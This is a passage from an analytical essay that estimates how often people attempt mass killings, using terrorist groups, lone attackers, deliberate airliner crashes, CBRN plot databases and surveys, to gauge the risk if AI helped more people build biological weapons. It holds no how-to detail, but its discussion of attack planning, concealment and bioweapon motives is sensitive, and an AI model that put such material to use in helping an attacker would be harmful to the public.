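Aum, R.I.S.E. and al-Qaeda all hoped to kill huge numbers of people with germs, chemicals or radioactive material, but three failures put only a loose limit on the chance of success. If each group had had a one-in-four chance of killing thousands that way, all three would still have failed 42% of the time, so their failures can't rule out odds that high. The cases also don't give a yearly rate of attempts, because nobody knows how many groups had similar wishes and never acted. Databases of attempts can widen the sample,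 but they include only the attempts that somebody noticed.

A vivid case can also lead people to overestimate the threat. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that after the Aum cult's attacks, several senior American officials and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Roughly 25 years after those attacks, no terrorist had killed even a thousand people with such a weapon.

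## Lone killers and insiders who wanted as many victims as possible

Someone who works alone has no recruits who might go to the police and no leader to flatter, but has to supply all the skill and labor. A few such people have tried to kill as many strangers as they could, and their choice of weapon was the main limit on how many they killed.

### Years of planning

Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian far-right extremist, spent years preparing his attacks of July 22, 2011. He set off a car bomb outside government offices in Oslo, killing eight people, then killed 69 more at a Labour Party youth camp on the island of Utøya. At his trial he said he had hoped to kill everyone on the island, where more than 500 people were staying. He had planned several bombs but found even one much harder to build than he expected. His manifesto discussed biological and nuclear weapons, though he used neither.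 He also had a reason to avoid a contagious weapon, since it would have infected the Norwegians he claimed to be defending.

On October 1, 2017, Stephen Paddock fired more than 1,000 rounds from a Las Vegas hotel into a crowd of about 22,000 at a music festival. He fired for about ten minutes and killed himself before police entered the room. Sixty people died, two of them years later. Paddock had bought more than 50 guns in the year before the attack and had looked into other crowded places. The FBI found no single clear motive, but thought he wanted to die and to become infamous.

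Breivik and Paddock planned carefully, but people who planned much less have killed more. In 2002 a mentally disturbed passenger started a fire on a Chinese airliner, killing all 112 people on board, according to transport security researchers Brian Michael Jenkins and Bruce Butterworth in intersec's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2023). In 2003 a suicidal man set fire to a subway train in Daegu, South Korea, and 192 people died. In both cases the victims were trapped and the fire spread on its own. Better advice might have made Breivik or Paddock somewhat deadlier, but a much higher toll would probably have required a different kind of weapon.

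Most lone attackers kill very few people. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) cites an average of 0.62 deaths per attack for lone actors and about 1.6 for groups. Lone actors in the United States are deadlier, perhaps because guns are easier to get there.

### Kaczynski and the anthrax letters

Amodei thinks that people able to carry out a very sophisticated attack seldom want to, but he names two exceptions, Theodore Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins, who both had doctorates. Neither seems to have wanted as many victims as possible, at least by the end.

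Kaczynski taught mathematics at Berkeley before moving to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. Most were meant for particular people, such as scientists and executives. The main exception was a bomb in the hold of an airliner in 1979, which filled the cabin with smoke but did not bring the plane down. In a 1995 letter to *The New York Times*, he wrote that he was glad this attempt had failed, because some of the passengers would have been innocent. His bombs became deadlier with practice, but he also became more selective about his victims. He evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, until newspapers published his manifesto and his brother recognized the ideas and style.

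Ivins was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland. In the fall of 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and two senators, killing five people and sickening 17. Ivins killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that he had acted alone. A National Academies review found in 2011 that the scientific evidence was consistent with his flask being the source of the anthrax but was not conclusive by itself.

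Some of the letters named anthrax, and others told the reader to take penicillin. Whoever sent them could have killed more people by leaving out these warnings. Investigators suspected that Ivins wanted to revive interest in his vaccine work, which would have required a frightening attack but not a huge death toll.

Amodei writes that even Kaczynski and the anthrax mailer lacked the ability to make or get a contagious weapon, and that this is why neither used one. Their aims explain it at least as well. Kaczynski wanted people to read his manifesto, and the mailer wanted people to know about the anthrax, so either man might well not have used a contagious weapon even if he had been given one. Two men are too few to show what other skilled attackers would do, especially as the man accused of mailing the anthrax may have been innocent.

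### Why insiders are a useful test

The argument about AI concerns what would happen if many more people could kill on a large scale. Some people already can because of their jobs. On any working day, an airline pilot could kill a hundred or more people within minutes, without any new skill or equipment. The number of pilots who do it gives some idea of how often people with the means to kill on that scale use them.

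Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot for the German airline Germanwings, was one of the few insiders who have used their jobs to kill many people. On March 24, 2015, he waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked the door and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board, himself included. Doctors had declared him unfit to work, but he had hidden this from the airline. The captain couldn't get back in because airlines had reinforced cockpit doors after the September 11 attacks to keep out hijackers.

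Other professions provide weaker evidence. Nobody has documented a virologist deliberately starting an epidemic, but a virologist who wanted to would still face months of secret work. Officers who look after nuclear missiles have more destructive power within reach than anyone else. But launching a missile takes several people and authorization from above, so the lack of unauthorized launches shows little about what a single officer would do if able.

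A rate calculated from the anthrax letters would also be misleading. If 1,000 people had worked with deadly anthrax for 20 years (both figures are invented), one attack would give a rate of 50 per million people per year. But this calculation covers only anthrax researchers, a group chosen because an attack had apparently come from one of them. A fair estimate would also have to include people at all the laboratories that handle other dangerous germs and have never produced an attacker.

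### How often pilots crash on purpose

*Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft* (Kenedi, 2016) lists six passenger airliner crashes between 1982 and 2015 that the pilot apparently caused on purpose. They killed 572 people. Jenkins and Butterworth compare the same six cases with more than a billion flights, which makes such pilots seem much rarer than they are. A per-person rate has to be based on the number of pilots, because each pilot makes hundreds of flights a year.

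The number of crashes is uncertain. Kenedi marks three of the six as only "probable", and governments and pilots' unions often dispute such findings. The true number may also be higher, because Kenedi thinks investigators tend to identify suicide only when the evidence is overwhelming. Three other cases might belong on the list:

- Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in 2014 with 239 people on board. Insurance Journal's *Murder-Suicides by Pilots Are Increasing Share of Aviation Fatalities* (2022) gives a total of 554 deaths since 2013, which adds up only if this flight is included, but nobody has established what happened to it.
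- A China Eastern flight crashed in 2022, killing 132. Flight data that American investigators released show that someone in the cockpit cut off the fuel to both engines, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash* (2026). One former investigator called it an intentional act. China has published no finding about the cause.
- An Air India flight crashed just after takeoff in June 2025, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. Investigators were increasingly focusing on deliberate action by a pilot, according to Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026). In July 2026 the Indian government said that they had so far found no defect in the locks on the fuel switches and had yet to finish their report, according to Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel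 switch* (2026).

The number of pilots is easier to estimate. AIN's *More than 250,000 New Airline Pilots Needed by 2027* (2017) cites the training company CAE's estimate of about 290,000 in 2017. The pilots' association AOPA quotes a more recent CAE figure of 382,000. There were far fewer pilots in the 1980s, so 200,000 is a reasonable guess at the average from 1982 through 2025, which gives 8.8 million pilot-years over those 44 years. The table shows deliberate crashes per million pilot-years, with a lower and a higher guess for comparison.

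| Crashes counted | Average of 150,000 pilots | Average of 200,000 pilots | Average of 250,000 pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (Kenedi's list) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 7 (adding China Eastern) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 9 (adding all three) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The rate is therefore about one per million pilots per year, or a little less. With only six events, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 1.5 per million because of chance alone, even if the six cases and the average of 200,000 pilots were exactly right.

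If a million people had some other weapon and used it at the same rate as pilots, we could expect about one attack a year. Some researchers assume a lower rate for biology. Righetti guesses that, in a given year, about 0.3 in a million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try to make a virus for an attack, and 0.03 in a million people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering. The pilot rate is two or three times the rate for people with doctorates and more than twenty times the rate for those with bachelor's degrees. Some gap makes sense, since making a virus takes months while crashing a plane takes minutes. Righetti also assumes that AI able to coach people through the work would double the share of science graduates who try, because more of them would expect to succeed.

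### From pilots to AI users

Pilots who crash on purpose want to die, but it is less clear that they want to kill as many people as possible. Kenedi found 65 pilots, most of them in small planes, who used an aircraft to kill only themselves, and 13 who also killed or tried to kill others. In all six airliner cases, everyone who died was on board, and none of the pilots aimed for a residential area. The China Eastern plane hit a hillside. The Air India plane fell on a medical college, but so soon after takeoff that the location is little evidence of anyone's intentions.

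In about 8.8 million pilot-years, there is no clear case of an airline pilot trying to kill as many people as possible. The 3/n rule of thumb for events that have never happened puts the rate below about one pilot in three million per year. The September 11 hijackers aimed at crowded buildings, but they were terrorists who had learned to fly and had never worked as airline pilots.

The most obvious reason to expect a higher rate among AI users than among pilots is that pilots are screened. They have regular medical examinations, and an airline can ground one who seems unwell, whereas anyone can open a chatbot account. It is hard to say how much the screening achieves. Kenedi found no pattern of background or motive that reliably identifies the dangerous pilots, and Lubitz was cleared to fly despite a history of depression.

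The general population offers a rough comparison for airline pilots. Kenedi puts the rate of murder-suicide among Americans at less than one in 100,000, and cites a study of 408 cases in which only 10% of the killers attacked people outside their families. Together these figures imply fewer than one case per million people per year outside the family, and most of those have only a few victims. Despite their screening, pilots do not seem to have a much lower rate. One possible explanation is that a suicidal pilot already has the means to kill a hundred people, which most suicidal people lack. Another is that nearly all pilots are men, who commit most murder-suicides. There have been too few crashes to tell how much either matters.

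Pilots also have colleagues beside them who can intervene, unlike someone working at home with an AI system. In five of Kenedi's six cases, the pilot was alone in the cockpit when he acted. In the sixth, on a Japan Air Lines flight in 1982, the captain put the plane into a dive just before landing at Tokyo. The first officer and the flight engineer fought him for the controls, and 147 people survived, including the captain. After the Germanwings crash, many airlines began to require two people in the cockpit at all times, though Germany dropped its rule two years later. Kenedi warns that a flight attendant, who is screened less than a pilot, might pose a new danger there.

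On the other hand, a pilot can act on an impulse that would pass in an hour. Making a biological weapon would require someone to stay willing for weeks or months, through setbacks that would give him many chances to reconsider or get help. This could easily lower the rate by a factor of ten or a hundred, while the lack of screening and colleagues would raise it by an unknown factor. The pilot rate is therefore most useful as a check on other people's guesses. It makes one in a billion seem too low for a quick and easy act, but it can't rule out that rate for one that takes months.

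### How often lone attackers reveal their plans

A long project also gives other people time to notice. Schuurman and colleagues studied 55 lone actors in Europe and North America, most of them jihadists, right-wing extremists or opponents of abortion. About three-quarters carried out an attack, and police arrested the rest while they were preparing one. Preparations often began months or years ahead. Only 26% took any measures to keep the plot secret, and 24% tried to hide their weapons or materials, which most kept at home.

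Researchers call it leakage when attackers reveal their motives or plans beforehand, deliberately or by accident. How common it is depends on what counts:

| What the attacker revealed | Share of the 55 lone actors |
|---|---|
| Extremist beliefs | 86% |
| Signs of suspicious and possibly violent activity | 58% |
| A wish to carry out some unspecified attack | about 33% |
| Specific intentions, such as killing a particular person | 26% |

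A better-known figure is the 76% in Hamm and Spaaij's *Lone Wolf Terrorism in America* (2015). Their database has 98 American cases from 1940 to 2013, but the 76% applies only to those after September 11, 2001, according to Quartz's *Lone-wolf terrorists often reveal their plans well before an attack*. Quartz says the 76% publicly revealed their plans, while Righetti says more loosely that they showed "some kind of leakage behaviour". CNA's *Fame Seeking Fixation and Leakage* (2026), which covers attacks in the United States, uses a still broader definition that counts an obsessive interest in firearms or mass violence as "broad leakage", so every offender with such an interest counts as having leaked.

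Righetti uses the figures to estimate how many people who could make a virus would also manage the practical side of an attack, such as avoiding the police. If everyone who reveals specific plans fails, at most 74% to 80% of attackers can succeed. But people who reveal something often still attack. In the sample of 55, 86% had told others about their extremist beliefs and 74% went on to attack, so at least 60% did both. While planning or preparing, 27% were already suspected by the authorities of involvement in terrorism. Friends may not take a threat seriously, and the police hear far more threats than there are attacks.

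The sample may also exaggerate how careless lone attackers are. Schuurman and colleagues chose most of their cases because much was known about the planning, and secretive people leave less information behind. They name Breivik and Kaczynski as exceptions who protected their plans, and warn that the most dangerous lone actors may be the hardest to find.

European research on ordinary cases by RUSI (2016), a defense and security institute in London, similarly found that lone-actor terrorists often announce their intentions and that 34% showed a change in behavior. But terrorists have a cause to promote. The National Institute of Justice's *What Can We Learn From the Similarities and Differences* (2017) compares them with mass murderers who have no political aim. The two groups behave very similarly before an attack, but terrorists are more likely to broadcast their plans. Paddock left no manifesto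 and apparently told nobody, so he would have been hard to catch by listening for threats.

AI could make leaks rarer by replacing some of the people who now hear them. In the sample of 55, 29% had help preparing, ranging from a hiding place to advice on weapons. A person who asks a chatbot for that advice, as some attackers already have, doesn't have to approach anyone who might call the police, although the company that runs the chatbot may notice.

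### Does one attack lead to others?

Mass shooters often study earlier ones, and the Columbine attackers still have imitators. It is hard to show that one attack causes additional ones, since the imitator might have killed people anyway. Towers and colleagues (2015) studied the timing of American mass killings with guns and found that the risk of another was higher for about 13 days after each one, and that each led to at least 0.3 more on average. If those inspire others at the same rate, ten original attacks become about 14.

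However, Lankford and Tomek (2018) examined mass killings in the United States between 2006 and 2013 and found no more clustering than chance would produce. Random events often bunch together, so a few shootings in one month are weak evidence that one caused another.

Suicide provides better evidence. Kenedi cites research by the sociologist David Phillips, who found that motor vehicle deaths rose by 9% in the week after a publicized suicide. Kenedi also sees signs that pilot suicides cluster after news reports of earlier ones. Two weeks after Flight 370 disappeared, while the media were speculating that its pilot had crashed it on purpose, another pilot turned off his transponder and flew a small plane out over the water.

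Tests that cover only the days or weeks after an attack would miss slower imitation. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 named Breivik as an inspiration, eight years after the attack in Norway. Within months, other gunmen cited Christchurch. Famous attacks probably influence later attackers' choice of target and style, but these cases don't show how many of those attackers would otherwise have done nothing.

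A first success with a new weapon could have a larger effect than another shooting, because everybody already knows that guns kill. Schuurman and colleagues argue that people seldom stay motivated unless they believe they can succeed. A successful biological attack by one person using a chatbot would remove much of the doubt that such an attack is possible, and some people who had never considered such a weapon might then begin to work on one.

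Whether imitators succeeded would depend on how hard the weapon was to make. Nearly anyone can drive into a crowd, and after a man killed 86 people with a truck in Nice in 2016, drivers attacked crowds in Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York within about 16 months. The 2001 anthrax letters were at least as famous, but thousands of hoaxes and false alarms followed, mostly involving harmless powder. Many people evidently wanted to cause the same fear, but almost none had anthrax, and most of the hoaxers probably would not have used it. If AI made a weapon easy enough for one untrained person to build, imitators could build it too, so the lack of deadly copies after 2001 offers little reassurance.

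## Counts of attackers and surveys of destructive wishes

The pilot rate covers one profession and one quick method. To get a broader rate, researchers count attacks of a given kind and divide by the number of people who might have carried them out. Rose Hadshar did this for terrorism in *How big are risks from non-state actors?* (rosehadshar, 2022). The Global Terrorism Database, a public list of attacks, lists an average of 10,600 attacks a year from 2010 to 2019, when the world had about 7.3 billion people. That is about 1.4 attacks per million people per year. The rate in Western countries was 0.3 per million.

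Hadshar also calculated rates for smaller groups, which range from 57 attacks per million among Northern Irish nationalists to 0.01 per million among American opponents of abortion and active environmentalists. She warns against ranking groups by these figures, because she defined some by political identity and others by whether they told a pollster that violence is sometimes justified. But definitions alone can hardly explain a more than 5,000-fold difference. A history of armed conflict can evidently push the rate far above the world average, so there is no single rate at which people turn to terrorism.

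Most of these attacks kill nobody. Using the same database, Righetti finds that only about a quarter of attacks in Europe and a tenth of those in the United States caused any deaths. Hadshar concludes that attacks meant to kill everyone must be far rarer than terrorism in general, but her data can't show how much rarer.

### Plots with unconventional weapons

The University of Maryland's Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database covers attacks closer to the kind that matters here. It lists plots and attacks since 1990 involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. From this database, Righetti reports 581 attempts to obtain such a weapon, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. Among individuals who sought biological agents, ten of 48 succeeded. He also cites an older count by Seth Carus, who found 14 cases in the 20th century of terrorists interested in biological weapons,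 eight of whom acquired them. Righetti thinks these success rates are probably too high, because failed attempts are easier to miss.

Righetti's 263 "successes" may also include failed attempts. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes a slightly later version of the database with 593 events. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and the rest were plots that people abandoned or the authorities stopped. Binder's breakdown by ideology uses "success" for the share of events that became attacks or attempts, and Righetti may use the word the same way. Only 65 of the 284 attacks definitely killed anyone. In total, the attacks killed at least 546 people in about 35 years.

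More than four-fifths of the attacks used chemicals, and only 28 used a biological agent. Since 2011, every biological attack in the database has used a toxin such as ricin, which can't spread from person to person. Very few of the attacks in the database therefore resemble the release of a contagious disease.

It also misses many people. Binder's team used only public sources, such as news reports and court records, where someone who reads about germs for a month and gives up will seldom appear. They also left out crimes without an ideological motive, including four of the five toxin attacks on US presidents since 2012.

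The United States accounts for 125 of the 593 events. Per person, that is about six times the rate in the rest of the world. Binder thinks the main reason so many identified plotters are American is probably that American courts and newspapers reveal more. If Americans are no more likely than other people to plot such attacks, the database is missing more than 80% of the cases elsewhere. The American count isn't complete either. Righetti found about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend such an attack.

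### From a count to a rate

The database covers the 34.5 years from January 1990 to June 2024, so the 593 events average about 17.2 a year. The world's population averaged about 6.8 billion over that period, which gives a rate of about 0.0025 events per million people per year, or one event a year for every 400 million people.

The table repeats this calculation for other definitions of an attempt.

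| What counts as an attempt | Number | Average population | Rate per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any terrorist attack worldwide, 2010–2019 | 10,600 a year | 7.3 billion | 1.4 |
| Public mass shooting in the US, 1976–2018 | 158 in total | 250 million adults | 0.015 |
| CBRN plot or attack worldwide, 1990–2024 | 593 in total | 6.8 billion | 0.0025 |
| CBRN attack or attempted attack, same period | 284 in total | 6.8 billion | 0.0012 |
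| Biological attack or attempted attack, same period | 28 in total | 6.8 billion | 0.0001 |
| Group that might have wanted an epidemic, 1970–2024 | 7 in total | 6 billion | 0.00002 |

Righetti cites the criminologist Grant Duwe for the count of mass shootings. The seven groups come from case histories that Hadshar collected for Righetti. She looked for groups that would have pursued a pandemic agent if biology had made it feasible. She found one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, including R.I.S.E., al-Qaeda and the Islamic State.

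The highest rate in the table is about 70,000 times the lowest. With a billion capable people, the rate for terrorism in general would mean 1,400 attempts a year, and the rate for the seven groups would mean one every 50 years. The first figure is certainly too high for mass killing, since most terrorists don't attempt it. The second is probably too low, because it leaves out anyone who wanted an epidemic but never joined a group or was noticed by researchers.

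The number of events also doesn't show how many people were involved, because one group can carry out many events and a single event may involve a dozen plotters. One group in China was responsible for 22 events in 1998 alone.

The estimated rate depends as much on the choice of population as on the choice of attack. Righetti takes 13 cases from 1993 to 2024 in which people pursued a biological agent other than a toxin. He assumes that half had a university education and divides that half by about 21 million people with a science degree and enough money to try. Over 30 years, this gives 0.01 attempts per million people per year. Dividing all 13 cases by the world's population gives a rate about 160 times lower.

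The lower figure is misleading because it counts billions of people as having decided not to make a biological weapon when they could never have made one. Righetti's figure doesn't have this problem, but it describes science graduates, who may differ from the people who would gain the ability through AI.

Conversions like these are easy to get wrong. Righetti also compares epidemic terrorism with the 32 publicly known plots to assassinate an American president since the Second World War. With an average of about 175 million American adults over that period, this comes to one plot per 400 million person-years, the figure in his appendix. His main text instead gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, which is about 30 times too high.

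Rates change over time too. Righetti calculates that about one American adult in three million became a serial killer each year at the peak in the 1980s, and one in 20 million by the early 2010s. CBRN plots have become less common since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten. An earlier version of the database, which Binder introduced in *Pick Your POICN*, had 517 events through 2017. Extending it to 2024 and searching again for older cases added only 76. A rate based on recent years would be lower than the one in the table, though a new weapon or a famous attack could raise it again.

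### Does education go with violent intent?

Amodei's suggestion that able people seldom want mass death is partly a claim about education. Binder's team also keeps a database of 541 individuals who used or tried to use CBRN weapons between 1932 and 2024, this time including ordinary criminals. They could establish the education of only 148:

- 5 had not finished high school.
- 38 had a high school education.
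- 51 had some undergraduate education.
- 54 had some postgraduate education.

The data can't show whether these plotters were unusually well educated. At face value, 36% had gone beyond a first degree, which would make them much better educated than the public, but reporters are more likely to mention a poisoner's doctorate than the lack of one. If none of the other 393 had any postgraduate education, the share would fall to 10%, a little below the share of American adults with a graduate degree.

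Twelve individuals in the database carried out plots that killed five or more people, for a total of 203 deaths. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Binder concludes that people who seek CBRN weapons generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, and that the rare sophisticated biological cases were crimes involving insiders.

In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that about 45% of the Islamist extremists whose field of study they could establish had studied engineering, far above engineers' share of university students. They found few engineers in violent left-wing groups. They doubted that Islamist groups had recruited engineers mainly for their technical skills, and pointed to frustrated careers and a personality that craves order and certainty. American serial killers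 have an average IQ of 94.5, according to a study that Righetti cites, slightly below the national average of 98.

The engineers are evidence against any general claim that technical ability and willingness to kill exclude each other. But most of them joined organizations with political or religious goals, and few of those goals required everyone to die. An engineer would also have to learn a different trade to grow a virus. The finding is therefore stronger evidence about who joins violent movements than about who would start a pandemic.

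The many biologists who have never attacked anyone are weak evidence for Amodei, because their record would probably look the same whether biologists were much more dangerous than the average person or much less. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people in the world have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money to attempt an attack. Suppose there had been that many for 30 years, and none had ever tried to start an epidemic. By the 3/n rule, those 4.5 million person-years would rule out only rates above about 0.7 per million, which is more than 250 times the rate for CBRN plots of all kinds.

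### The need for chaos

Counts of attackers leave out people who would like a catastrophe but do nothing to cause one. Surveys might find some of them. The best-known attempt is the "need for chaos" scale that Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) describe in *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*. They define this need as a wish to destroy the existing order so that something new can begin. Participants rate how strongly they agree or disagree with seven statements. One is "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". Another expresses the thought "just let them all burn" about political and social institutions.

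Petersen and colleagues ran eight studies in the United States between 2018 and 2022, with 10,921 participants in all. Among the 1,004 adults in the first study, the average score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most people rejected the statements, but a minority agreed somewhat or strongly with many of them.

The size of this minority depends on the cutoff researchers use. Elwood's *Why do some people want to watch the world burn?* (2021) gives a figure of about 40%, including people who merely did not disagree with such statements. Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* reports that about 15% of Americans desire chaos. In PsyPost's *Need for Chaos study shows some people only support disruptive activism* (2022), the researchers discuss a figure of 20% and add that a considerable fraction of these people imagine rebuilding institutions without violence.

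That last figure comes from *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, in which Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues studied the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They distinguish people who want to rebuild society from people who enjoy destruction for its own sake. A person who says that Congress should burn may be angry about politics without wanting to hurt anyone.

Petersen and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why people spread hostile rumors. High scorers were more willing to share damaging stories about both Democrats and Republicans, including the party they supported. PsyPost's *The need for chaos is linked to the sharing of conspiracy theories* (2023) reports that a later study also linked the need for chaos to sharing conspiracy theories, but described the roles of chaos and partisanship as "more nuanced" than earlier work had suggested. Neither result concerns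 killing. Columbia Journalism Review's *Chaos Theory* notes that the researchers do not draw a necessary connection between the need for chaos and violence. They describe their results as being about thoughts people entertain while sitting alone at a computer.

One statement on the scale does concern mass death. Respondents rate how much they agree that they "fantasize about a natural disaster wiping out most of humanity" so that a small group can start again. For *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, Bertrams and Krispenz (2026) recruited 817 German speakers online and gave them a translation. The average answer to this statement was 1.60, where 1 means strong disagreement and 7 strong agreement, and more than half chose 1.

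Even sincere agreement with this statement falls well short of intending to kill everyone, because the disaster is natural, the respondent does nothing to cause it, and some people survive. No representative survey seems to have asked people directly whether they would kill everyone. Informal polls on internet forums have asked similar questions, but only a handful of people vote in them, and some of those are probably joking.

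Bertrams and Krispenz found that people with a higher need for chaos were more likely to justify political violence. The correlation was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Their sample was not representative, and more than two-thirds of the participants were men. They also question how the need-for-chaos scale works. Petersen and colleagues had added two statements in favor of order, to guard against people who agree with everything. In the German data, answers to these two were only weakly related to answers to the other seven. The two statements seem to measure how much someone values rules rather than whether they want to destroy anything.

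### Why surveys can't find one person in a million

Suppose one person in a million wants to kill everyone and would admit it. A survey of 10,000 people would have only a 1% chance of including such a person. If one respondent in a thousand clicks the wrong button or answers as a joke, the same survey would produce about ten false admissions. A larger survey doesn't help, because a sample of a million would produce one true admission and a thousand false ones. Even a follow-up question that removed 99% of the false admissions would leave ten for every true one.

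An error rate of one in a thousand is optimistic. Of the 825 people who gave complete answers in Bertrams and Krispenz's study, five failed a simple attention check. Another three said at the end that they had not taken part seriously, after the researchers assured them that this would not affect their payment. Those three alone amount to about 3,600 per million, and anyone who joked without admitting it would add to that number.

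Careless survey answers tend to make a very rare wish look more common than it is, because nearly every honest answer is at the bottom of the scale and almost any mistake is upward. For common opinions, careless answers in opposite directions may partly cancel out. SIOP's *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025) notes that inattentive people, as a group, score closer to the middle of a scale than attentive people. In a dissertation on careless answers, Kupffer found that about 76% to 84% of participants in an online study had answered with care, so roughly a fifth had not.

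In the German sample, the statement about wiping out most of humanity averaged 1.60. Random answers could explain up to about two-thirds of the amount by which that exceeds the lowest possible score. If a fifth of the sample had answered every statement at random and everyone else had strongly disagreed, this statement would have averaged 1.60, but so would the others, and the one about destroying beautiful things averaged only 1.41. That limits people who answered everything at random to about 14% of the sample. Some people therefore probably did mean to agree, at least a little.

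Careless answers can also create false correlations. Somebody who clicks at random will appear to have both an unusual need for chaos and an unusual tolerance of political violence, so a few such people can make the two look more closely related than they are. *Careless Responding*, a paper in a psychology methods journal, warns that failing to remove careless participants often produces spurious or inflated findings of this kind. Carelessness may explain part of the correlation of 0.48, since a single attention check is unlikely to catch everyone.

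People who answer honestly may still never act. According to Hadshar, for every million American Muslims who told pollsters that suicide bombing is sometimes justified in defense of Islam, there were about 23 terrorist attacks a year. For every million Republicans who said that political violence is sometimes justified, there were 0.21 right-wing attacks. Nearly everyone who endorsed violence in either group did not carry out an attack, and the two rates differ by a factor of about 110, so nobody could work out the number of attacks from the poll alone. Hadshar suspects that the figure for Muslims is inflated, because moderate Muslims may be less willing to give that answer on such a politically charged subject.

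### Estimates of how many would try

David Althaus, who studies the danger from malevolent people, said in an online discussion that he knew of no estimate of the number of omnicidal actors. He was more interested in people like Hitler and Stalin, who did not want to destroy the world but did terrible harm with the power they had.

Righetti has since produced something close to such an estimate. He asks how many people would make a serious effort, lasting at least a month, to cause an epidemic. He distinguishes them from people who only say in a survey that a pandemic would be good, and from people who would press a button to start one but wouldn't make that effort.

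In one of his methods, Righetti uses the sizes of online communities and the frequency of internet searches to guess that about 450,000 Americans hold beliefs that might justify an epidemic, such as hatred of humanity or a longing for the apocalypse. He then estimates how many hold a violent version of these beliefs, how often such people commit crimes, and what share of the crimes would involve an attempt at a pandemic. His middle estimate is one attempt per 2.1 billion person-years, with a range of 120 million to 38 billion. Online communities are full of jokes and idle talk, so even the 450,000 figure is doubtful, as he acknowledges.

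He averages this result with rates based on past attacks and gets one person in a billion per year, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. But the model in his main text uses a rate about 30 times higher for science graduates, and the mistake about presidential plots may explain part of the difference.

If a billion people could carry out such an attack, Righetti's best guess would mean one attempt a year, with a range from one every five years to 20 a year. These would include attempts by people who wanted an epidemic for revenge or attention, so fewer would be attempts to kill everyone.

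## Whether easier access to lethal means leads to more deaths

Estimates of how many people would try to start an epidemic are based largely on people who had no realistic way to do it. Giving people the means might raise that number, because someone who has never seriously thought of killing thousands might begin to if it became easy. The number might also stay about the same, if determined killers find a way to kill despite the obstacles and everyone else would leave even an easy weapon alone.

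If easier access to lethal means leads more people to attack, AI raises both the per-person rate of attack and the number of people capable of it. Multiplying today's rate by the larger capable population would then give too low an estimate. If killers who are denied one method switch to another, an AI system that refuses to help them saves lives only when the other method is less deadly.

Nobody can experiment with access to weapons of mass destruction. But governments and companies have often made ordinary lethal methods harder to get, which public health researchers call means restriction, and researchers have counted deaths before and after. Skeptics expect substitution, in which people who can't use one method switch to another.

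Easier access to lethal means can increase the number of attempts, make attempts deadlier, or lead people to switch methods without adding attempts. If a suicidal person switches between two equally lethal methods, the number of deaths stays the same, but a mass killer who switches from a gun to a contagious disease could kill ten million people instead of ten.

### What happens to suicide when a method disappears

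The best evidence concerns suicide. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies of restrictions on poisons in 26 countries. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 earlier reviews, which covered 179 studies of several methods.

The table shows four well-known restrictions and the Netherlands, where the outcome looks very different. The figures for gas and barriers come from Lim and colleagues, those for Sri Lanka from *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, and those for Israel from *The Airman's Edge Project*, a paper on preventing suicide in the American military.

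| Restriction | Suicides by the restricted method | Suicides by other methods | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nontoxic household gas, England and Wales | down 83% | up 5% | down 33% |
| Nontoxic household gas, Netherlands | down 97% | up 66% | up 31% |
| Pesticide bans, Sri Lanka | down 50% | up 2% | down 21% |
| No army guns at home on weekends, Israel | down 70% | not given | down 40% |
| Barriers at bridges and cliffs, several countries | down 86% at those sites | up 44% at other jumping sites | down 28% for all jumping |

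British household gas was poisonous until suppliers gradually replaced it with a safer kind, mostly during the 1960s. They did so for commercial reasons, which makes the change a natural experiment. Gas had accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Most people who would have used it apparently did not kill themselves in some other way once it was harmless, since the rise in other methods offset only about 8% of the fall in gas suicides. Another study, covering a different period, puts the rise in other methods at 28%. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* notes that overdoses rose in England and Wales, mainly among women and younger men, so some people did switch methods.

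Gas suicides almost disappeared in the Netherlands too, yet more people killed themselves than before. Gas suicides fell by about 14 per million people while suicides by other methods rose by 34 per million, so switching could explain at most about 40% of the rise in other methods. In Belgium, the rise in other methods was nearly ten times the fall in gas suicides. Something else was pushing suicide up in both countries. Other causes could also have affected the British result. If suicide was already falling there, a comparison of before and after would hide some of the switching.

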